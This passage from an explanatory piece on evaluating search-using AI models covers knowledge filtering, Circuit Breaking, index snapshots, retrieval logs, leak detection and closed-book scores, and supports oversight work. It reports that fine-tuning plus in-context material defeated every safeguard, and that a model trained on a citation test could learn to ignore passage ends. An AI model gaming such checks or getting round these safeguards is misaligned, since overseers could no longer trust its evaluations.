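Adding Circuit Breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, so filtering and Circuit Breaking work well together. But every defence failed when the researchers both trained the models further and put the abstract in the context.

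Keeping knowledge out of the weights makes a model safer when it works offline or when the dangerous material is hard to find. It helps much less when the model can search a collection containing that material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can use such a search tool could also read the results directly, so the model may add little. Their test doesn't settle how much it would add, because it asked models to find an answer in one abstract, which is much easier than locating several papers and combining them. A model with little background knowledge might struggle with the harder task.

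Filtering also gives more control to whoever runs the index. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database that its model searches only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could then use information that the public version of the model lacks. This restriction can't work for a model with public weights, because anyone can connect such a model to their own index.

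### Which checks would help?

A frozen copy of the index, or snapshot, lets a tester repeat a test and separate changes in the model from changes in its sources. Suppose a company tests two versions of a model against snapshots from January and June and records the percentage of safe answers. With invented figures:

| Model | January index (%) | June index (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90 | 82 |
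| New version | 91 | 80 |

A company that tested only the old version in January and the new one in June would see the score fall from 90% to 80% and might blame the new training. The full table shows that the new version does slightly better on the January index and that the change of index caused most of the fall. The new version also lost more from that change, 11 points compared with 8 for the old one.

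Snapshots go out of date, so the company would have to repeat the test as the live index changes. A developer that buys search results may also be unable to freeze the index. It can save the results that one model received, but a new version may write queries that have no saved results. A closed collection can still contain test answers. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, which seems to use selected sources, and found no leaks on a general medical exam but a 78% leakage rate on questions taken from articles in PubMed, a database of medical papers.

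Retrieval logs help overseers investigate individual errors and find leaked answers. They need to include the text that the model received, because a web address may lead to different text a month later. They also contain users' questions, so keeping them creates a privacy risk. Wang and colleagues note that commercial research agents typically show a summary and links but not the full search record. Han and colleagues could run their full set of experiments only on Perplexity's agents, because other companies offered fewer controls over sources.

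Software can help overseers read the logs, but it can miss answer leaks. On one set of medical questions, Wang and colleagues' detector found 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified, with no false alarms. Logs can also help show where a query came from. *LiveBrowseComp*, for example, traced many queries to the model's own guesses. But logs can't show which passages affected the answer.

Tests that alter the sources come closer to showing what caused an answer. A tester can remove the cited page and ask again. If the answer changes, the page probably influenced it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used another page or its own knowledge, and a closed-book test can help distinguish these. Testers can also plant false answers in the sources to measure the adoption and override rates, and add correct sources that contradict the model to see whether it also accepts corrections.

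Khan and Bhuyan suggest also using their citation test in training, penalizing the model when its citation moves to the altered passage. That might improve citations, but it would make the test less useful as a check. They always put the copied words at the end of a passage, so a model could learn to ignore the ends of passages without citing any more faithfully. Overseers would then need a test that the developer had not trained on.

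Of these measures, publishing closed-book scores takes the least work. The scores show how much of its performance a search agent could achieve without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* gave six models four tests meant for agents with tools, but let them use none. On average, the models solved 38.9% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. Comparing closed-book scores across successive versions of a model could also reveal a loss of stored knowledge that good search results would hide. If the scores fell, overseers would have a reason to try to recover the missing answers.

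A closed-book score alone is not enough to judge a model's dangerous knowledge. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues would look safe on that score, but they could answer many of the same kinds of questions when given the relevant text. Developers who filter their training data should therefore publish both closed-book and open-book scores, and test the model again with the search tools its users will have.
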